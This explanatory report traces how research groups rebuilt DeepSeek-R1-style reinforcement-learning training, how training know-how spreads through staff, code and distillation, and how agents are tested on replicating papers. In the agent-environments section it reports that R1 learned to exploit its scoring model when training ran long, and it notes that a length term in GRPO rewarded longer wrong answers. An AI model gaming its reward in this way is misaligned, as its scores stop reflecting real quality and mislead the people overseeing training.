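G is the number of answers and Lᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens. The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives to token t of answer i, divided by the probability the model gave that token when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, as in PPO. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

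### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. Accuracy rose with more training and with longer thinking. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training questions or how it scored the answers. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage."

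DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025, with a paper and the model's parameters. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024. Nature published a later version of the paper that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In it, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe R1 and a second model, R1-Zero. They made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

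R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers, and applied reinforcement learning again.

DeepSeek published this method but not its training data or code. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1-Zero's training data as coming "from unknown sources." In TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025), Hugging Face engineer Elie Bakouch complained that there was "no open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models available."

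The Nature version gives many settings, some of which a reader would be unlikely to guess. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty for moving away from it never held the model near its starting point. After 8,200 steps, it doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and performance jumped. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, it set the clipping parameter ε to 10, compared with the usual 0.2. Guo and colleagues write that this setting "plays a crucial role," because a low value removes the gradients of many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

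These two values of ε may not be comparable. The formula in Nature uses the probability of a whole answer, which can change much more than the probability of a single token. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.3 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20 times more likely. Someone who copied the value of 10 into a program that clips token by token might not be running DeepSeek's algorithm.

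The published figures for the data are also hard to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 questions. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists at most 88,000 questions in mathematics, code, science and logic. Readers cannot tell whether R1-Zero also used questions that the supplement does not list.

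### DAPO: recovering 17 missing points

The most informative rebuild, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 March 2025, six months before the Nature version of the R1 paper. The team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to reproduce a smaller experiment than R1 itself, in which DeepSeek had applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and reached 47 percent on AIME 2024. The team's first run with plain GRPO reached 30 percent. Other groups had similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper omitted critical details.

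They then added five techniques, one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that reach the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

The first addition fixed a mistake much like the one with the balanced pole. The program had penalised every answer that reached the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound but unfinished. Ignoring these answers made training steadier. Yu and colleagues later added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit of 20,480.

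Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from ε = 0.2 to 0.28, leaving the lower one at 0.2, because the model had begun to write nearly identical answers to the same question. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent in one round, while a token at 90 percent can rise all the way to 100. Training therefore strengthens what the model already prefers and explores little else. A token that rose by the maximum every round would need 22 rounds to get from 1 to 50 percent under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

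The largest gain came from discarding questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong. These questions contribute nothing to the update, and as the model improves, it gets more and more questions completely right, leaving far fewer useful ones in a batch of 512. The new program keeps sampling questions until it has a full batch of useful ones. Generating the extra answers takes computation, but the model needed fewer training steps, so total training time hardly changed.

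The finished system beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The individual gains are less certain, because each depends on what the team had already added. The team also trained on its own 17,000 questions, and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number that a program could check easily. The answer to one question, for example, changed from 11 − 2√6 to 19, the sum of 11, 2 and 6. The table does not include the effect of this rewriting.

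DAPO therefore does not show which details DeepSeek had left out. DeepSeek kept the penalty for moving away from the reference copy and updated the copy, while Yu and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. ByteDance's result is closer to emulation than to replication, although its failed first run is good evidence that the named method was not enough.

In January 2025, Hugging Face began *Open R1*, a public project to rebuild all of R1. The project has three steps: copying R1's smaller distilled models, repeating the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and repeating the whole sequence of training stages. On 26 May 2025, the project announced that it had completed the first step, which relies on R1's own outputs. Its news page does not report that the other two are complete.

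### The same flaw in five programs

Four days after DAPO appeared, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) offered a different diagnosis of GRPO, focused on its division by answer length, 1/Lᵢ. If the model writes two wrong answers, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 10,000, both have the same negative advantage, but each token in the longer answer receives only a tenth of the correction. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by writing more. Some growth in answer length during training may come from this formula, although DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's growing answers as a sign that it was learning to think longer.

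Liu and colleagues also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. They removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right." In their experiment, this method kept wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

The same flaw appeared in PPO code. PPO's formula does not divide by answer length, but all five open-source programs that Liu and colleagues examined did. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every input has the same length and the division is harmless. Someone who implemented PPO from the paper and someone who downloaded the code would have trained with different algorithms without knowing it. The habit resembles Collins's unrecognised knowledge, except that it probably did some harm.

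### What the base models could already do

Liu and colleagues' own recipe reached 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training took 27 hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost about $430 at two dollars per chip per hour. The cost was low largely because of the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen's mathematical models answered questions best without any surrounding instructions, which is odd for models supposedly trained only to continue text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data.

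Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already, because if the model never reaches a correct answer, every reward is zero. Liu and colleagues got a minimal gain when they applied it to a small Llama model, but a much larger one after they had trained the model on more mathematical text. Some of what looks like skill in reinforcement learning therefore comes from earlier decisions about data, which developers disclose poorly. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) extended this kind of training to a range of open base models and tracked behaviors such as backtracking and verification.

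DeepSeek's starting model had advantages of its own. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" during training, when R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often while reconsidering its work. Liu and colleagues tested the starting model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without any reinforcement learning and found that its responses already contained "Aha," "wait" and proposals to check its results. Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that the pretraining text contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say DeepSeek did not include these answers deliberately.

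The supplement also compares PPO with GRPO on a mathematics task, and the result resembles the earlier dispute over PPO and TRPO. With its λ setting at the usual default of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. When DeepSeek changed λ to 1.0, PPO came close to GRPO. Most of GRPO's accuracy advantage over a standard PPO program therefore came from the value of λ, though GRPO still needs less memory because it has no second network.

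### Details that raise the ceiling and details that save time

In October 2025, a group from Meta and several universities published a much larger test of such choices. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned mathematics. They fitted each run with the curve

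R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R(C) is the share of test answers that are correct after computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, M is the computation needed for half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A detail can change the ceiling, the speed or both.

The number format had a large effect on the ceiling. Developers use one program to write answers quickly and another to update the model. The two programs round differently, so they produce slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. The ratio r should be exactly 1 before any update, but rounding shifts it, and training treats the rounding error as a change in the model. Calculating the final layer in 32 bits in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain is unlikely to be chance, because three identical runs of the team's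 final recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. The paper on MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, had described the same fix earlier in 2025.

Most other details mainly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the advantages, including DeepSeek's and Liu's, and found similar performance. How they averaged over tokens made some difference, but less than the number format. The loss formula mattered more, and two newer formulas reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO's.

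Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. Even the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. A developer would call the 32-bit calculation essential after testing it on a simple recipe, but might call it redundant after testing it only inside ScaleRL. Switching the loss formula back to DAPO's also left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

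Small experiments can also point in the wrong direction. Models trained with small batches or shorter limits on answer length improved faster at first but ended with lower performance. A group with little computing power could therefore test its options carefully and still choose the wrong ones. Each of the later experiments in the study took about 16,000 chip-hours, roughly 75 times as many as Liu and colleagues' whole training run, and on newer chips. But the resulting recipe is public and contains no new method, so other groups can use it without repeating the search.

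*ScaleRL*'s largest run, at 100,000 chip-hours, closely followed the curve fitted to its first half. That makes reinforcement learning look more predictable than it does in Yu and colleagues' account, where small changes in data or settings grow into large differences. Both may be right, because Khatri and colleagues found that less stable recipes broke down before a reliable curve could be fitted. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues this work by examining how best to allocate computation for sampling answers.

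### Recognising a successful rebuild

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem and attempts each once, its score has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging over 32 attempts, as Yu and colleagues did, cuts this to 1.6 points. Their score's rise from 30 to 50 is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain the one-point gain from weighting tokens equally. It could also explain their three-point lead over DeepSeek, especially since training again with a different seed would produce a different model.

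Hugging Face tested the distilled models that DeepSeek had released. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 63.0 percent on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0. Hugging Face did no training, so neither a bad recipe nor bad data can explain the difference. DeepSeek reported using between 4 and 64 attempts per problem, but not how many it used on each benchmark. Hugging Face used 64 and thinks the number of attempts probably explains such gaps. If DeepSeek used only four, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. If it also used 64, the gap is more than four standard deviations and must have another cause.

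The wording around a question can matter more than the training. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own template | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 38.2 |

A researcher who started with DeepSeek's template could report a rise from zero to 38 percent even though training had only restored an ability that the template had suppressed. The same table lists the model's AIME score with the question alone as 0.2 percent, but the reported average is correct only if the true score is about 20 percent. Anyone who compared a new model with the printed score would greatly overestimate the improvement.

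The groups also sampled answers differently. Yu and colleagues used a temperature, or degree of randomness, of 1.0, and Hugging Face used 0.6. Liu and colleagues took the single most likely answer and cut it off at 3,000 tokens, so their 43.3 percent means 13 of 30 problems. These scores are all reported as AIME 2024, but a difference of a few points between them means little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) is about such pitfalls and how to make results reproducible.

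### Environments for training agents

*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that by September 2025 researchers were extending R1's methods beyond mathematics and coding. Developers of agents, which act through tools such as a browser or a command line, have to build environments rather than just a list of questions. Each environment consists of software in which the agent can act, a task, and a program that scores the outcome.

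To prepare programming problems for training, DeepSeek collected 7,655 from two competition websites. The websites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs to generate new ones. It discarded tests that accepted solutions failed, and kept those that known wrong solutions failed. If someone rebuilding the model uses tests that are too weak, the model is rewarded for programs that don't work. DeepSeek also took 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, each with tests that the faulty code failed.

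Running the code that the model writes is another problem. *Open R1* does this in sandboxes, which isolate the code from the rest of the machine, and uses extra software to stay within the sandbox providers' limits when many sandboxes run at once. Tests of large software projects take so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such projects. Guo and colleagues say this is why R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek-V3.

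Developers also need to know when a reward is no longer reliable. For general questions, DeepSeek used a model to score R1's answers, but R1 learned to exploit the scoring model when training went on too long. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A different scoring model would probably have different weaknesses, so another developer could not safely copy the 400-step limit.

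Training environments can also have too little noise. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) explores training agents in deliberately noisy environments to make them more robust. A report that lists the number of tasks but omits this noise would leave out part of what the agent learned from. Feuer blamed part of Marin's lag on a shortage of public reinforcement learning data, and the public recipes for mathematics do little to fix that shortage.

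### Why the rebuilding went so fast

DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics score within four months, although OpenAI had withheld its method. ByteDance then took about two months to match a smaller result from DeepSeek, whose method was public. The missing details lowered the score of ByteDance's first run by 17 points, but they delayed the team by at most those two months, which also included ordinary work on data and software. These cases are weak evidence that secret details cause longer delays than secret ideas.

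The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already revealed much of the idea. In its announcement, it told competitors that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning worked and that more of it worked better. DeepSeek was already working on the subject, having published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning seven months before o1. It may have made substantial progress toward R1 by the time of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may also have had o1's method long before September 2024. The four months between the announcements could therefore be longer than the delay that secrecy caused, or much shorter than OpenAI's actual lead.

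DeepSeek also had most of what it needed in DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, only 3.75 percent of the computation used for pretraining. A company without such a base model would have needed far more time and money. ByteDance and Liu's group also avoided that expense because they could download Qwen's models and adapt existing training software.

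Mathematics made the search even easier because a program can mark thousands of answers without human help. A team that gets 30 percent knows within one run that something is wrong and can try another change. Tasks without a reliable checker lack this feedback, and Guo and colleagues regard them as an open problem for this kind of training.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether DeepSeek rediscovered o1's method or found a different one that works about as well. Hugging Face had more to work with when it tried to reproduce R1, because DeepSeek had published the sequence of training stages and a score for each. After four months, Hugging Face had completed only the step that could use R1's own answers.

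## How know-how spreads without a paper: people, code and model outputs

Hugging Face and ByteDance both had more than a paper to work from. Hugging Face had R1's answers, and ByteDance had Qwen2.5-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released. Know-how also moves between laboratories through people who change jobs, published code and records, and the outputs of finished models.

### People who change jobs

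Hiring can transfer every kind of knowledge that Collins described. A new employee remembers settings that her old team left out of its papers, and can tell her new colleagues things they would not have thought to ask about. She can point at a loss curve and tell them to stop the run. She also brings habits whose importance nobody has noticed. British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser in much the same way, through visits and exchanges of staff.

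Anthropic is the clearest case in AI of know-how moving with people. Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, including the first two, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, helped found the company in 2021. A commenter on Ben Cottier's research guessed that Anthropic matched GPT-3 internally within about six months. Meta released OPT 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, but most of that time passed before Meta began, and Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days. It is therefore unclear whether experience made Anthropic faster. It may have made the model better, since OPT fell short of GPT-3, but Anthropic did not release its early models for comparison.

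A single researcher can also carry know-how, though the effect is hard to isolate. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper. He told Cottier that the people who later built Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then gave the work an organisational push. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this speedup came from insiders, from the paper, or from the excitement that followed it.

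Some know-how spreads without anyone changing jobs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts for the research organisation RAND on how AI methods leak. The experts thought that leaks through people were highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Someone could pick up an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism from an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But a complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to pass on from memory.

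An engineer who changes jobs knows how such a pipeline should work but cannot lawfully take the pipeline itself with her. Her new employer still has to write the code, collect the data and adapt both to its own machines. If it lacks the chips or the staff, her knowledge is worth little. She may also know only part of the recipe, especially if her old laboratory limited what each team could see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend such limits but warn that the strictest ones would slow research. Her knowledge also goes out of date, sometimes within weeks.

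### What the lawsuits have established

Competition for staff in 2025 and 2026 led to several lawsuits over trade secrets.

| Suit | Main allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Xuechen Li | An engineer took confidential files before leaving for OpenAI | Still open in June 2026; Li denies wrongdoing |
| xAI v. OpenAI | OpenAI induced xAI staff to reveal secrets | Judge dismissed it for good in June 2026; OpenAI asked for $1.04 million in legal fees in July |
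| Scale AI v. Mercor | A former Scale employee took confidential documents to a rival supplier of training data | Scale filed it in September 2025 |
| Apple v. OpenAI and two former Apple employees | They took confidential hardware designs and documents | Apple filed it in July 2026 |

The courts have established very little about what know-how passed between these companies. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported xAI's claim that Li, who had helped train its Grok model, took trade secrets in July 2025, shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI stock. In September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order, which was not a finding that Li stole anything, kept him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its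 confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

xAI's suit against OpenAI went further. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and that Li and one other had taken source code with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI and not what OpenAI had done. xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, because xAI should have investigated before it sued.

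The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and wanted the methods behind Grok 4. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past work. She found nothing to show that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal secrets or knew that he might have done so. OpenAI denies acquiring xAI's secrets. Lin did not have to decide whether Li's presentation contained any secrets.

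California law protects documents much better than know-how. The state does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Its courts also refuse to assume that a former employee will inevitably use her old employer's secrets, as the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees was legal, but that it would be a problem if they had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

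An engineer may therefore take her feel for a training run to a rival, but not a file listing her team's settings. Even if she took the file, her former employer would struggle to prove that the rival had used it, because one can seldom tell from a finished model which document influenced it. Tishler suggests looking for suspiciously fast progress. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, an expert testified that nobody could have developed the rival's technology in the ten weeks after an employee left, and the court accepted this as evidence. This argument would be weaker for language models, because developers often match one another within months using public methods.

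### Well-funded teams that fell behind

Some well-funded developers have read the same papers as everyone else and still fallen behind, perhaps because they lacked experienced people. Meta is a natural test case. After its Llama 4 models were poorly received in April 2025, it made a very large investment in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Gizmodo.

However, Meta already had experience with large pretraining runs, having kept one going on 16,000 chips for 54 days when it trained Llama 3. It may have lacked experience with reinforcement learning, or it may have made bad choices that an experienced team could also have made. Scale sold training data, so Meta may have wanted better data as much as better people.

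Cottier's nine case studies of GPT-3-like models provide somewhat better evidence. He ranked a shortage of expertise as the second-largest obstacle to building such models, after a shortage of computing power. He meant the skill needed to get a large training run to work, which he thought mattered more than the ability to discover new algorithms. His ranking supports the view that engineering skill is harder to acquire than ideas, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. A proper test would compare teams with the same chips and papers but different amounts of experience, and companies have no reason to arrange one.

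### What Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed supplied

Code can spread much faster than people because anyone can download it once it is public. In September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper, Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a program for training language models too large for one chip. It made tensor parallelism, which splits large matrices across several chips, available to developers who could not have implemented it themselves.

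The main idea fits on one line. A simple feed-forward network computes f(XA)B, where X is the input, A and B are matrices of parameters, and f is a function applied separately to each number. Suppose two chips divide A by columns into A₁ and A₂, and B by rows into B₁ and B₂. Then

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂.

Each chip can compute one of the two terms by itself, so the chips exchange results only once, to add the terms. Dividing A by rows instead would require another exchange, because the chips would have to add their partial results before applying f. Developers could work this out from a paper, but they would still have to write code that does the same for attention, sends gradients back through the split matrices, and saves the pieces so that training can restart.

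Microsoft's DeepSpeed reduces the memory each chip needs. In ordinary data parallelism, every chip stores the whole model and Adam's two running averages for each parameter. For a model with 175 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, that is 2.1 terabytes per chip, too much for a chip with 80 gigabytes. DeepSpeed can divide these numbers among the chips and fetch the parameters when a layer needs them. With 992 chips, each would permanently store only about 2.1 gigabytes.

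EleutherAI used Megatron and DeepSpeed to train GPT-NeoX-20B, and BigScience used them to train BLOOM. For OPT-175B, Meta AI combined Megatron's tensor parallelism with its own open-source program, Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which does much the same job as DeepSpeed. Building on Nvidia's public Megatron code, Meta reached a speed per chip about 17 percent higher than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware.

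OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3. Nvidia's engineers had to work out for themselves how to train models of that size efficiently, and in 2021 they published an extended version of Megatron, their training code. After that, other developers did not have to solve the problem themselves. One graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, thought that even a high-school student could do it with Megatron's code and enough money.

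That was too optimistic for a model of GPT-3's size. Sid Black, who led work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron and DeepSpeed ran fast but were frustrating and slow to extend. Meta and BigScience both had Megatron, yet OPT's loss diverged repeatedly and BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trial failed. The code could split a model over hundreds of chips, but the teams still had to work out which learning rate to use and when to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

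### What playbooks, open projects and weights reveal

Some developers have tried to write down this kind of judgement. OPT's logbook was an early example, though readers had to pick out the lessons from daily notes. In October 2025 Hugging Face published the *Smol Training Playbook*, a book-length guide based on training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. It explains how the team decided what to test and what they did when something went wrong.

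The SmolLM3 playbook describes a bug in tensor parallelism, which splits matrices across chips. After about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than the team expected from their earlier, smaller model, although the loss curve had looked normal. The engineers eventually found that every chip holding part of a split matrix had used the same random seed, so parts that should have started with different values started out identical. They corrected the seed and restarted training. A paper would normally describe only the successful second run. Readers of the playbook learn about the bug, and also learn to compare a new model with an older one early in training, even if the loss looks fine.

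Fully open models go further by letting readers check such advice. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code and copies of the model from different stages of training. Another group can take a copy from before reinforcement learning, change one setting, and see what happens without paying for the pretraining. Marin's developers post their experiments while they are still running, so following them is more like telephoning a working laser laboratory than reading an article. During the spikes in the 32-billion-parameter run, an outside researcher suggested a remedy.

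Records still have gaps, because the engineers can write down only what they noticed, and they usually learn which details mattered after something has failed. The advice also depends on scale. SmolLM3's team used 384 chips, so its playbook is less useful to someone running so many chips that one fails every three hours. Large companies have experience at that scale, but they have more to lose by publishing it.

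Developers who release only a model's weights give away part of the recipe, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. The files and the code needed to run them show the number of layers, the tokenizer, the number of experts, and the use of QK-norm, which is part of the network. Gradient clipping, z-loss, Adam's small constant and the learning rate schedule affect only training, so they leave no obvious trace in the files. Failed runs leave no obvious trace either. Other developers can therefore learn a new architecture quite well from the weights, but very little about the engineering that made training work.

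Someone who starts from a downloaded model does not need to know how its developer pretrained it, even if the paper leaves out the recipe.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation lets a developer do something similar when the weights are secret. The developer sends questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The developer doesn't need to know how the teacher was trained to produce those answers.

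Training on a teacher's solutions saves the most work on problems the student can hardly ever solve. Suppose the student succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. In reinforcement learning with 16 answers per question, there is a 0.16 percent chance that any of them is correct, so the student almost always learns nothing. One correct 5,000-token solution from a teacher gives the student 5,000 predictions to practise on. The student's developer can also skip much of the work of designing rewards, choosing clipping limits and keeping reinforcement learning stable.

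DeepSeek's results show how much a developer can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024. When it instead trained the same model on R1's answers, the score was 72.6 percent. R1 itself scored 79.8 percent, so using its answers reduced the gap from about 33 points to 7. The comparison slightly understates what reinforcement learning can do, since ByteDance later got 50 percent from the same model with a better recipe, but most of the difference remains.

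Distillation does not reveal the method that produced the teacher model, and the student model's developer still needs a good pretrained model to start from. The teacher's owner can make copying harder by hiding the teacher's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, so that the student's developer gets only the conclusion and a summary of the reasoning.

### Allegations and replies

Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but training on a competitor's outputs without permission is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded.

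In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was widely used and called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.

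In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading American models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Caixin Global (2026) describes a joint report of 8 September in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They alleged that DeepSeek had used it to generate data for R1, and that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

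DeepSeek partly answers this in its R1 paper, saying that it did not deliberately include the OpenAI answers in its pretraining text. Companies outside China also use distillation. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, as Beck Reed Riden also reports. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter defending distillation as an essential technique and asking for targeted rules against unlawful extraction.

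Musk's admission is the strongest evidence that a leading developer has trained on a competitor's outputs, because he had nothing to gain by making it up. The other evidence consists of accusations from competitors or from a government that wants to protect them. These may well be correct, since a company can see who uses its service, but outsiders cannot check its records. Even complete records would show only which answers a customer received, not whether it trained on them. A customer testing its own model against Claude would also send large numbers of structured questions.

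No court has ruled on whether such copying is illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid using model outputs to build competing models, but trade-secret law generally allows people to buy a product and study how it works. In the closest precedent, a program collected 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A US appeals court held that collecting quotes on this scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single one. Caixin Global quotes a Chinese specialist who thinks American companies have lobbied politicians instead of suing because there is no clear legal definition.

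### Why the gap in methods may be larger than the gap between models

The alleged 16 million exchanges would be enough to matter for post-training. They would be 20 times the roughly 800,000 selected answers DeepSeek used to train R1, although they were split among three companies and some may have been useless. Distillation could have replaced much of the reinforcement learning recipe. But it could have replaced very little of the rest, because the exchanges would amount to only billions of tokens, and pretraining Reflection AI's Beam took 23.8 trillion. Even if all the allegations are true, the accused companies still had to find nearly all their pretraining text elsewhere and keep their own large training runs stable.

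According to Just Security, Chinese models have lagged the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If some of those models learned from American outputs, that figure partly measures how quickly a developer can copy a model that is already on sale. Their developers might need longer to reach the same performance by their own methods. A model trained on another model's outputs can also do well on questions like those it learned from and worse on unfamiliar tasks. Benchmark scores would then understate the gap between the models themselves.

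Nobody has measured how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the accusers' disclosures do not show this. One test would be to train the same base model with and without the copied answers, as DeepSeek did with Qwen as the base model and answers from R1, but only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

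The uncertainty also affects the fastest catch-up on record, DeepSeek's release of R1 four months after o1. If DeepSeek trained R1 on answers from American models, its speed is weaker evidence that it rediscovered OpenAI's method. But o1 did not show its full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied that directly. R1-Zero, which by DeepSeek's account learned through reinforcement learning without sample solutions, came within two points of R1 on AIME. If that account is true, copied answers can explain only a small part of DeepSeek's success in mathematics, not counting any the base model had already learned from the web.

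## AI agents that replicate research

A developer who cannot hire experienced people could use an AI agent to work out the details missing from a paper. The agent writes code, runs it and reads the results. Because it was trained on much of the field's public text and code, it may be able to supply standard practices that the paper omits. It can also try many settings and keep the best. Researchers have been testing both abilities since 2025.

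### Rebuilding papers from scratch

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent received a paper and had to write all the code itself, without looking at the authors' version. The testers then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine to tell new results from numbers copied from the paper.

One author of each paper helped to write its rubric, which splits the replication into small requirements that a submission either meets or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, covering the code, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. People needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead, after checking its grades against those of human experts.

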